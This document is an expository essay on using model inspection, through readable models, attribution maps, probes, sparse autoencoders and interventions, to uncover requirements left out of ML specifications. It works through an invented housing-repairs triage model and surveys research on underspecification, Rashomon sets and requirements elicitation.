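# Using model inspection to find requirements that nobody wrote down

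## Requirements, specifications and what it means to inspect a model

In software engineering, requirements engineering means finding out what people need from a system and writing it down so that others can build it. The written requirements are usually incomplete. Omissions are easy to overlook in machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, because a model can score well on every test while relying on something its owners would reject. Model inspection means looking inside the model to see what it relies on. This is possible at least in principle, and the hope is that it can reveal forgotten requirements.

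In an invented example, a housing association with 20,000 flats commissions a model to sort written repair requests from tenants. The association asks in its brief for a ranking that puts emergencies first, catches 95% of the requests that its staff marked as emergencies over the past ten years, takes under a second and doesn't use a tenant's name, age or nationality. The supplier delivers a model that meets the brief. Some months later, a housing officer notices that tenants who send a short, misspelt message about a burst pipe wait days longer than tenants who describe the same problem in three fluent paragraphs. This happens because staff had tended to mark a request as an emergency when the tenant wrote well and kept complaining, and the model learned that pattern from their records. Nobody at the association wants this, but nobody had thought to rule it out in the brief.

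### Requirements and specifications

A stakeholder is anyone whom the system affects or whose wants it should serve, so the tenants count even though nobody consulted them. A requirement is a condition in the world that stakeholders want the system to bring about or respect, for example, that two tenants with the same leak wait equally long. A specification is whatever people provide to direct the system: a document, a prompt, a training objective, labelled data or a set of tests. Elicitation is finding out what stakeholders require. A requirement is unwritten when no part of the specification states it. A specification gap is a difference between what the specification allows and what stakeholders want.

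The idea that requirements concern the world and not the computer owes much to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave sums up its message about the environment, meaning the part of the world around the machine: for requirements "it is the only thing". Students still learn the paper's vocabulary from pages such as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, where a requirement expresses what the customer desires, a domain assumption describes how the world is without or in spite of the machine, and a specification is something that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirements. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between the three as

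E, S ⊢ R

Here E describes the environment as it will be once the machine is running, S describes what the machine must do at its boundary with that environment, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. (Jackson's S is narrower than the sense of "specification" above, since it covers only events and states that machine and environment share.)

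Jackson's main example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read sensors. Whether the car stops in the right place also depends on facts about the lift. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts 10 inches, the same program still satisfies S, but it leaves a step of 1.75 inches that people could trip over.

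A false assumption in E is one way a gap can arise. *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter (Easterbrook, 2004), gives an example involving passwords. A door that opens for a valid password keeps strangers out of an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves, but it fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. The housing association made this kind of mistake when it assumed that any fault staff marked "emergency" was dangerous.

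The association also never listed equal waits for equal leaks in R, and even a careful deduction cannot protect a requirement that is missing from the list. S can also be too weak for R even when the list is complete and the assumptions are true. A model that must catch 95% of emergencies may miss every gas leak if gas leaks make up less than 5% of emergencies. In that case the requirement was written down, but the 95% target did not guarantee that the model would meet it.

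These can be hard to tell apart. Someone could fairly say that "emergencies first" already covers the tenant with the misspelt message, so the fault lies in E alone. Easterbrook's checklist helps a little: did the analysts discover all the relevant requirements, did they discover all the relevant domain properties, does the specification satisfy the requirements given those properties, and does the program satisfy the specification? If the program doesn't satisfy the specification, that is an ordinary bug and not a specification gap.

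Some requirements cannot be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. With ordinary lift equipment no program can do this, because the signals the machine receives don't distinguish one passenger from another. Similarly, a trained model cannot meet a requirement that depends on something its inputs do not record, and the remedy is better inputs.

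### Why people leave requirements out

Haste explains some omissions. Another cause, which is harder to remove, is tacit knowledge. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. Polanyi argued that we know the details of the face only by relying on them while we attend to the whole, and that a detail loses its meaning when we focus on it alone. His *The Logic of Tacit Inference* calls our awareness of the details subsidiary and our awareness of the whole focal. Similarly, a repairs officer with twenty years' experience may read a message and foresee a flood, but be unable to explain which words suggested it.

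Requirements engineers use the term more loosely. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a conference panel, lists four reasons why a customer's knowledge may not reach the analyst who is collecting requirements. The customer may keep it back for some advantage, may not realise its value, may try and fail to put it into words, or may not know that they hold it. Polanyi's point bears on the failure to find words and on knowledge that people do not know they have; it has little to do with a customer who is being cagey. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, give a formal definition that is closer to Polanyi. For a piece of information k\*, a customer c and an analyst a:

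tacit(k\*) = relevant(k\*) ∧ accessible(c, k\*) ∧ ¬expressible(c, k\*) ∧ articulated(c, k) ∧ ¬accessible(a, k\*)

The customer can draw on k\*, which matters to the project, but cannot fully express it. They express something related, k, from which the analyst cannot work out k\*.

Ferrari and colleagues also classify knowledge by what the customer and the analyst are each aware of, using a scheme from Gervasi and colleagues that extends Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known and unknown unknowns. A known known is something the customer has successfully conveyed to the analyst. A known unknown is something the customer has not said but the analyst suspects is there and can ask about. An unknown known is something the customer could in principle say but the analyst has no idea exists. An unknown unknown is something neither is aware of. One of their 34 simulated interviews revealed an unknown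 known when an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings and the analyst asked whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files. The historian checked whether this was important, then replied that there was no digital archive and that many of the pictures that mattered were on paper. In another interview, certification was an unknown unknown. The customer wanted a smart elevator and discussed its functions and safety at length with the analyst, but neither thought of certification. Authors use these labels slightly differently. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, put known unknowns among the things that users do not know, whereas for Ferrari and colleagues the customer typically does know them.

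In the housing case, the wish for equal waits was an unknown known, since any manager would have agreed to it if asked. The staff's habit of favouring fluent writers was an unknown unknown, and it made the wish worth stating. Inspecting a model could conceivably reveal the habit, but the wish has to come from people.

Existing techniques struggle here, which is a large part of the reason to try something else. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, used this classification to assess the standard techniques. For unknown knowns, they recommend open-ended interview questions, rate workshops and prototypes as having limited potential, and describe what observation and scenarios yield as "serendipitous discovery". For unknown unknowns, they found no single technique that solves the problem. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018), in *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*,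 tried to elicit clinicians' knowledge of the early signs of dementia, and are similarly guarded about structured aids such as card sorting. They add that what experts cannot say often shows in what they do. Training data often consist of records of what people did, including their bad habits.

Machine learning uses "unknown unknown" in a different sense. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applies the phrase to inputs on which a model is highly confident and wrong, and calls low-confidence errors known unknowns. In its example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats confidently labels a white dog a cat. Colour is a proxy cue here, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but is not what anyone wants the model to rely on. The requirement in this example is already clear, because everyone wanted dogs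 labelled as dogs and anyone could supply the correct label. The housing model, by contrast, may agree with the staff's label on every request, with high confidence, and still violate a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### What specifies a trained model

Hand-written software usually has a specification one can point to, but a trained model's specification is spread across at least four places. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) describes how most approaches generate rules from a set of examples and a fitness function, the formula that scores how well the model is doing. Data scientists choose both, usually without involving a requirements engineer. The specification also includes the tests used to decide whether the model is good enough to release and the written instructions that steer a language model.

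The data, the objective and the tests can each fail to match what people want. Data contain whatever was in the records, as the housing association discovered. The objective and the tests reduce what people want to a number, which may measure it poorly. One of the four data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed gave the example of a tool for finding errors in a dataset. If 10% of the entries are wrong, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate.

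People put up with this because training can work for behaviour that is hard to describe. Rob Ashmore of the British defence laboratory Dstl writes in the University of York's *The importance of intent* that developers can collect examples of a behaviour that they could not describe precisely. Ashmore gives an example from conventional aviation software, the rule that engine thrust reversers should work only when the aircraft is on the ground. Two switches that sense weight on the wheels seem sufficient, but one can break. Adding a check that the wheels are turning helps, but a crosswind can put the aircraft down on one leg, or a wet runway can make the wheels slide. An engineer who works through the rule by hand meets these cases one at a time. With a trained model, somebody has to ask whether the data and the tests include them, and Ashmore admits that this can be difficult to answer with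 confidence.

Spreading the specification across documents and labels also makes it less clear what counts as "unwritten". If a few hundred labels happen to respect a requirement that no document mentions, the requirement has been stated only weakly, because the same labels will normally fit many other rules. Several models can fit the data equally well while relying on different things, and a model that behaves properly in training may pursue a different goal in a new setting.

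### Looking inside a model

Model inspection means examining a model's learned structure, or a readable description derived from it, rather than only its outputs. Two remarks in Vogelsang and Borg's interviews show why it might matter for requirements. One data scientist said that tools exist to correct discrimination, but that you have to know beforehand which attributes to correct for. Another suggested ranking the features that a trained model relies on, to see whether religion decides who gets a job. Ranking features doesn't require a list of attributes chosen in advance. However, this was only a suggestion in an interview, with no case to support it, and inspection methods differ considerably in how much the investigator must already suspect.

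Some models are readable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules or an additive model. In an additive model, the prediction is a sum of separate contributions, one for each input, so an analyst can plot each contribution as a curve. If the housing model had been additive, with message length among its inputs, a manager could have seen urgency rising with length. The curves show the whole model, so a reader can find such a pattern by going through them, without suspecting it beforehand. A data scientist in finance told Vogelsang and Borg that constraining models in this way lowers their predictive power, but that customers usually prefer the constrained models anyway. A curve can also mislead when two inputs move together, because the model may divide their joint effect between them more or less arbitrarily.

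An attribution map scores how much each pixel or word influenced a single prediction. Software computes the scores either from the gradient (how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly) or by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. The result is usually a heat map that shows which parts of the input were influential, and the viewer has to work out why those parts matter. If a map highlights a tenant's whole second paragraph, the model could be responding to the word "ceiling" or to good grammar.

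A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. A researcher picks a property, such as whether the writer is fluent, and trains the probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. A more basic limitation for finding unwritten requirements is that researchers can only train probes for properties they have already thought of.

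Sparse autoencoders try to get round this. The autoencoder is a second network that takes an activation vector x and re-expresses it as a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero for any given input, from which it rebuilds an approximation x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

or some close variant. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active, and λ sets the balance. Nobody chooses the features in advance. People name them afterwards, by reading the inputs that activate each one most strongly, and a feature that fires on long, well-punctuated complaints might make a housing manager sit up. The names are guesses, however, and the features may split a concept, merge two, or miss one altogether.

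In an intervention, an experimenter changes the model's internal activity and observes the effect on its output. They can set a feature to zero, strengthen it, or copy in the activations that a different message produced. If suppressing the supposed fluency feature makes the model rank the burst pipes alike, then the model was very probably using that feature, which neither a probe nor a feature label can establish. A large enough change may push the network into a state that no real input would cause, where its behaviour is hard to interpret. The experimenter also needs a candidate first, so in practice interventions are better for checking a suspicion than for forming one.

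Behavioural testing means running the model on chosen inputs and judging the outputs, without examining the internals. It works on models whose owners keep the internals private, and it measures what stakeholders will actually experience. Lakkaraju and colleagues use it to search for confident errors. Their method treats the model as a black box. It groups inputs that have similar features and confidence scores, samples from the groups, and uses a limited number of human labels mostly where errors have already turned up. But the method needs somebody who can give the right answer for each input. A tester who never thinks of fluency will not write the same complaint once well and once badly to compare the results, and will see nothing odd in the result for either message alone. However, use is itself a long behavioural test, and the officer in the invented case needed no access to the model's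 internals.

The boundary between the two approaches is blurry. Hiding words to build an attribution map involves running the model on altered inputs, and an intervention ends with someone judging an output. Both count as inspection because the investigator uses them to learn what the model relies on.

### Three questions for any case

Stories of models that turned out to rely on something unwelcome are easy to find, but readers can easily read too much into them. Three questions help determine whether inspection revealed an unwritten requirement.

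1. Was the requirement missing, or written but unmet? If the housing association's brief had already demanded equal waits, finding the fluency habit would have been debugging. That is useful work, but it is not elicitation.

2. Did inspection or behaviour reveal the problem first? The officer noticed the waits. An engineer who afterwards plots urgency against message length is explaining a fault that behaviour had already exposed.

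3. Did anyone then adopt the requirement? Long messages might really describe worse leaks, in which case the association could look at the same curve and decide to keep it. Until someone with a say in the matter accepts "same leak, same wait" and puts it into the brief, the data or the tests, there is a finding about a model and no new requirement.

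## The argument that inspection exposes gaps in a specification

A well-known argument for inspecting models starts from the idea that people usually state machine learning problems incompletely. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a model needs to be interpretable, meaning that someone can explain it in terms a human understands, when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They see no need for explanation where little depends on the output or where long use has shown that a system works, and give ad servers and sorting post by postcode as examples. In other cases, they think an explanation is one way to make the effects of gaps in the problem statement visible.

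They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Combining several readings of a missile's position leaves some uncertainty about where the missile is, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has measured. One of their examples is a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Better estimates of each drug's effect on cholesterol would not help, because the system would still be solving the wrong problem. Similarly, with another ten years of repair requests, the housing association could learn more precisely which messages its staff mark as emergencies, but not that anything was wrong with how they marked them.

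Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of incomplete problems is wider than unwritten requirements. It includes scientific curiosity, and trade-offs between goals that people have written down in full. They also illustrate their claim with scenarios and do not test it. It is easier to test when split into four premises:

1. The specification admits many models.
2. Stakeholders' wants separate these models, so that they would accept some and reject others.
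3. Inspection makes the separating property visible.
4. Stakeholders who see the property recognise it as wanted or unwanted.

The first two premises together imply that the specification has a gap, and the other two imply that inspection will find it. The evidence that gaps exist is much stronger than the evidence that inspection finds them.

### Many models fit the same specification

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. In 2001 he called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people describe the same murder differently. The models in question form a Rashomon set, which Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define as

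R(F, f\*, ε) = { f ∈ F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f\*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, f\* is a reference model, usually the one with the lowest loss, and ε is the extra loss people will tolerate. Rudin, Chen and colleagues advise making ε as large as possible without the extra loss mattering in practice, to leave more models to choose from. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% of accuracy as a typical tolerance. The loss covers only the part of a specification that a computer scores during training. If the specification also requires an answer in under a second, fewer models remain.

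A tolerance of this size can matter. Suppose the right label always equals cue A, and cue B agrees with A in 99% of 1,000 training cases. A model that outputs A makes no mistakes, and one that outputs B makes about 10. If ε is 2% of cases, both models belong to the set.

The developers then test the B model on 200 new cases from the same source. The two models give different answers only when the cues disagree. The chance that the test contains no such case is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%, and both models would then score 100%. The B model has about a 68% chance of scoring at least 99%, and few people would investigate a score that high. If the cues agree only half the time once the B model is in use, the model will be wrong half the time.

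Anyone who knows about B can do this arithmetic and treat the 13% as ordinary uncertainty. Developers who have never thought of B have no reason to do the arithmetic, and their problem is incompleteness. Reading the model's rule would show them B, even if no test case did. Few examples could favour inspection more, since the rule has one term and takes no special skill to understand.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in realistic systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In one of their simpler illustrations, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious.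 Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. In the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

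They did something similar with the language model BERT, producing 100 versions that score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The versions' scores matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked professions with women or men, and compared this with the share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to performance on the task. A version could be accurate without relying on gender, and whether it relied on gender depended largely on the random seed.

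More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 classifiers of medical images, 50 for each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design. The 50 copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the most accurate copy in their group. Yet the copies disagreed on 1.2% of cases in one blood-cell group and about 50% in one breast-ultrasound group. The 50% figure needs some caution because the tests could miss large differences in accuracy. In another breast-ultrasound group, they could not separate copies whose accuracy varied by up to 16%, so some of these models may simply have been worse.

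It is less clear which problems have the most varied sets of good models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the effect to noise, such as the many accidents that decide whether a borrower defaults, and suggests that it may be weaker for images and language, where there is little doubt about the right label. But D'Amour and colleagues found copies diverging on images and language, and D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, thinks the effect is more pronounced in complex models. They disagree partly because Rudin is mainly interested in whether simple models can match complicated ones, and D'Amour in whether near-identical complicated models behave alike outside the training data. Both could be right, which would be a problem for inspection, because on images and text there would be many models to tell apart and perhaps no readable one among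 them.

### When the labels themselves carry the fault

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another kind of gap, structural failure, in which the training data favour a model that people don't want. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have done worse on the test.

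The housing association's problem is of this kind, since a fair model's predictions would differ from the staff's labels and so have a higher loss. A fair model might therefore fall outside the Rashomon set. So the argument for inspection holds even if the specification admits only one model, as long as that model is bad.

However, the difference affects how people might find the fault. When a pipeline is underspecified, developers can train several copies and look at the cases on which they disagree, without inspecting any of them. When the fault is in the labels, all the copies are likely to share it. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every copy in a group misclassified, which comparing the copies would not have flagged. They had correct labels to check against, but the housing association does not. Inspection has an advantage here in principle, because inspecting one copy could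 reveal a fault that all the copies share.

### Whether the differences matter to anyone

Models can differ in ways that nobody minds. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models trained to predict loan defaults from data supplied by the credit-scoring company FICO. They measured how much a model relied on a variable by scrambling that variable's values and recording how much the model's loss rose.

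| Model | Test accuracy | Rise in loss: external risk estimate | Rise in loss: credit inquiries in the last six months | Rise in loss: share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, but the models differ greatly in which inputs they rely on. A lender might not care which model is used, but an applicant might, because someone turned down over card balances can pay them off, while it is harder to know what to do about an external score. The table doesn't settle whether giving applicants a reason they can act on is a requirement.

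*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls it reasonable to assume that a large set of good models includes some that rely more on features people trust. The BERT experiment supports this assumption in one case, since many people would reject the versions with strong gender associations and keep the others.

D'Amour and colleagues' results give limited support to the argument for inspection, because the researchers knew their requirements before they tested the models. They wanted classifiers to cope with pixelated images and language models not to rely on gender, and they wrote a behavioural test for each, which they call a stress test. Their experiments therefore show that the gaps are real and that behavioural tests expose them once somebody has named the requirement. The researchers recommend more precise requirements, more knowledge of the subject and better data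 collection. They doubt that averaging many models is enough, because where models vary widely on a stress test, the average can do worse than the best model. Inspection adds something only if it helps people who don't yet have a requirement to test.

### What inspection can miss

A description of a model does not include what people want from the model, so a reader with no stake in housing repairs would have no reason to question a curve that shows urgency rising with message length. The usual reply is that people can recognise a violation of a requirement they never put into words, much as Polanyi thought we recognise a face we cannot describe.

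Rudin, Zhong and colleagues offer some support from experience. They report that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they see flaws in it to fix. They also report that users apply knowledge nobody specified in advance when suitable software lets them browse many good models. Rudin recalls a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, in which complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. The team could show the simpler models to the power company's engineers, whose comments helped it correct the data and refine the problem.

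These are recollections by people who build readable models, and they don't include a count of the flaws that users overlooked. It is also unclear whether the engineers supplied a requirement or just corrected data. Still, this kind of recognition does seem to happen when people with a stake in the model see it.

Another difficulty is that descriptions show what is present more readily than what is absent. A reader could study every term in the system from Doshi-Velez and Kim's cholesterol example and find nothing objectionable, because the problem is that no term concerns whether patients take their pills. To notice the gap, the reader must already be thinking about adherence, and someone who had thought of it could have written it into the specification.

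Omissions are easier to find when a model's description is short and complete. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show a decision tree for the loan data that has only seven leaves and is about 72% accurate. Anyone can compare it with the list of 23 available variables and see which ones it leaves out. Comparing models also helps, because a variable that matters to one good model and not to another gives people a reason to ask whether it should count. For example, the additive model makes little or no use of revolving credit, which is easy to overlook until the model is compared with the logistic regression. Neither method helps with facts that nobody recorded, such as which tenants depend on electrical medical equipment. Experimenters can measure whether people notice a missing concept, but the logic alone gives little reason to expect that they will.

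Another problem is choosing which model to inspect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes Breiman's concern that when many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. An inspected model shows only one way of filling the gap in the specification. In the two-cue example, developers might happen to train a model that uses A, inspect it, find nothing wrong and approve it. The specification still allows the model that uses B, and next year's retraining may well produce it. An inspection that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a specification is complete.

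Requirements are supposed to outlast any one model, so it is better to look for them by inspecting the whole Rashomon set, even though only the deployed model affects safety today. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes a measure called model class reliance, which gives the smallest and largest importance that a variable has across all the models in the set. If the smallest value for fluency were zero, the association could forbid the use of fluency with almost no loss of measured accuracy. If the smallest value were high, every good model would depend on fluency, and the association would have to examine its labels.

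How far this works depends on the type of model. Software can list every good model of some simple kinds, such as small decision trees. Lockfisch and colleagues consider a complete survey infeasible for complex models such as neural networks. For those, researchers usually retrain with different seeds. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an empirical Rashomon set because it contains only the good models that the chosen training procedures reached, so a property missing from fifty retrained copies may still appear in the next one.

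### When the description is wrong

Rudin, Chen and colleagues discuss a case in which, they argue, the description of a model was inaccurate. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to it, found that race was important in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues call this reasoning faulty because a model and its approximation can rely on different variables, but they add that how COMPAS depends on race is still unclear.

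A description can also mislead when every number in it is right. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a simple example. Let Y be the quantity to predict and X₂ something unrelated to it, and suppose the other input is

X₁ = Y − X₂

Adding the two inputs gives Y exactly, so the best linear model weights them equally. X₂ is a suppressor variable, which means it carries no information about Y but removes noise from an input that does. Haufe and colleagues list a wide range of attribution methods that mark such variables as important, including the scrambling method behind the loan table. Readable models have the same problem, because anyone reading the model sees the weight on X₂.

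This could easily mislead a housing manager. A good model that scores urgency by counting alarming words would discount for length, because longer messages contain more of those words regardless of how serious the problem is. A manager might see the model's urgency scores fall as messages get longer, think this unfair to tenants who explain themselves, and forbid the model to use length. Tenants who write long messages would then get inflated scores, which is close to the fault the association should have been worried about.

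The standard reply is to check the description by intervening. In the two-cue example, an experimenter can change B while holding A fixed and see whether the output changes. This would catch a description that named the wrong cue. It would not have helped the manager, because the model does respond to length, and an intervention would confirm that. To understand why the model responds to length, the manager needs to know how length and alarming words are related in the data. Haufe and colleagues' main complaint about methods that look only at the model is that they leave this out.

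Another reply is that, in elicitation, a false description can still bring out a real want. If the manager reads, wrongly, that a model favours fluent writers and says that it must never do so, the association has gained a sensible requirement from a mistake. A description that leaves out a real preference for fluent writers has no such benefit, since it would only reassure the manager.

### Discovering a requirement or creating one

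The argument assumes that the requirement existed before anyone saw a model violate it. In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have been thinking of ruling out dice when they made the request. It seems not, yet the objection is fair. The book also discusses people who lay down rules for a game and then find that following them leads somewhere they had not foreseen. They naturally respond, "I didn't mean it like that", and Wittgenstein thought that such cases help clarify what it is to mean something.

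On one reading, the requirement in the dice case existed as a disposition. The parent had not thought about dice but would have refused if asked. The requirement that equal leaks get equal waits looks similar, since any manager would have agreed to it beforehand. On this view, inspection discovers a requirement when it leads people to say what they would have said if asked earlier.

That works only if the answer doesn't depend much on how the question is put, and psychologists have good evidence that it sometimes does. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews the experiments and concludes that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking about them, rather than reporting preferences they already had.

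Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When people had to choose between them, they picked each about equally often. But 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. Slovic explains this partly by what people pay attention to, since a question about money draws attention to the amounts, while a choice draws attention to the odds.

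The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to address 13 possible objections to the effect, including the suspicion that people behave oddly in front of psychologists, and still found it. Later researchers eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

If this carries over to requirements, a manager might object to a feature when shown a chart of feature weights but accept it when shown the waiting times it produces. It may not carry over fully, because people have little reason to prefer one of two bets with the same average value, while a dislike of leaving a burst pipe for days because of someone's spelling is probably much more stable. The worry is more serious for closer calls, such as whether a tenant who complains five times should move up the queue. People who grade a language model's outputs also change their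 criteria as they go, so these shifts aren't limited to gambling.

Asking again later may help show whether managers already held an objection before they saw the curve. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had gone a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An association could therefore show its managers the curve, record their objection, and ask again the following week in a different format. An objection that disappears was probably formed in response to the curve, while one that persists is more likely to have existed beforehand, although people may also simply stick to what they said in a meeting.

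When people disagree about what they want, it is harder to claim that inspection discovered a requirement. Tenants may want equal waits for equal leaks, while repairs officers want persistent complaints to count because, in their experience, a tenant who keeps ringing usually has a serious leak. The finance department may care most about leaks that damage the flat below. If they have all held these views for years, inspection may discover three wants, but the association has no single requirement until somebody with the authority to decide weighs them up. That person creates the requirement that goes into the brief, even if inspection discovered all the wants behind it. Whoever sees the curve first may also have an advantage in arguing for their view.

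The distinction has practical consequences. If the association already required equal waits, the model was failing tenants from the first day, and the association plausibly owes something to those who waited. If managers created the requirement at the meeting where they saw the curve, the model broke no standard that anyone held at the time, and the change applies from then on. The answer could also affect whether the supplier has to pay for the repair.

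Whether inspection finds requirements or helps create them affects how researchers can measure its success. If the requirements already exist, researchers can count how many a method finds and how many it misses. If the method helps create them, there is no fixed list to count against, and a method that produces many objections may just be good at provoking them. Researchers can get a clear count by planting a fault that everyone already agrees is bad, but they would learn little about cases where people haven't made up their minds.

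## Field studies of how software projects find unwritten requirements

Software teams found forgotten requirements long before anyone could look inside a trained model. Analysts interview people, watch them work, talk through scenarios and show them prototypes, and users complain about whatever still goes wrong. Model inspection is worth doing only if it finds requirements that these methods miss, or finds the same ones sooner.

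### How often requirements are missing

The broadest evidence comes from *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a survey with complete answers from 228 companies in 10 countries. One respondent for each company or business unit picked the five most critical problems they had experienced from a list of 21. They picked "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements" most often. It was chosen by 109 respondents (48%), of whom 34 ranked it first and 43 called it a major cause of project failure. Poor communication between the team and the customer came second with 93, though slightly more respondents (45) called it a major cause of project failure.

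The result doesn't depend on one country. Brazil supplied about a third of the sample, and *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports its answers separately. In Brazil, 31 of 74 organisations (42%) chose missing requirements, which leaves 78 of 154 (51%) in the other nine countries.

These figures are the shares of respondents who consider the problem serious. Nobody counted missing requirements, and a respondent could have chosen the item because of one bad project. "Hidden" also covers requirements that a customer knew about and withheld.

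For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies, each about one finished project that the practitioner chose. Ten (42%) said that stakeholders had trouble understanding or expressing their needs and priorities. One described stakeholders who never mentioned certain things because they assumed the developers would build them, and some requirements were still missing at the end. Twenty of the 24 had used meetings or workshops and ten had used interviews, but only two said that end users took part directly. The interviewees were mostly on the supplying side, so they may never have heard about omissions that affected only end users.

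### Interviews

Analysts bring out unstated knowledge in interviews mainly through follow-up questions. The analyst asks an open question, builds a picture of the work from the answer, and asks about whatever doesn't fit. If a repairs officer says "we do the urgent ones first", the analyst can ask how the officer knows which are urgent, and then ask about the last case that was hard to judge, which gives the officer something specific to recall. However, the analyst has to notice that the first answer left something out.

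In a 2015 paper, *Ambiguity as a resource to disclose tacit knowledge*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi argued that a confusing answer is often a sign that the customer is assuming something the analyst doesn't know. The analyst should therefore say what they understood and let the customer correct it. The question to the art historian about .jpg and .tiff files worked this way.

Software can look for similar clues in documents. *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements* (Emebo, Varde and Daramola, 2021) proposes a tool that flags vague verbs such as "supported" and "handled" and weak words such as "normally", then suggests an explicit requirement for an expert to accept or reject. The tool would have found little to flag in the housing association's brief, which was quite precise about everything it mentioned. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from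 Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) applies a language model to interview transcripts from industry. The model first extracts the explicit requirements, each with a timestamp and source passage, and a further step looks for latent ones. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check what the method overlooked.

To measure how much an interview misses, researchers need a complete list of what there was to find. In *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) listed the requirements, concepts and processes in two simplified problems, a battery-recycling process with 51 of these elements and a messaging service with 54. Across ten studies, 134 people, mostly master's students, played the analyst. In eight of the studies, they interviewed someone playing the client, usually for 30 minutes, and then wrote down everything they had learned.

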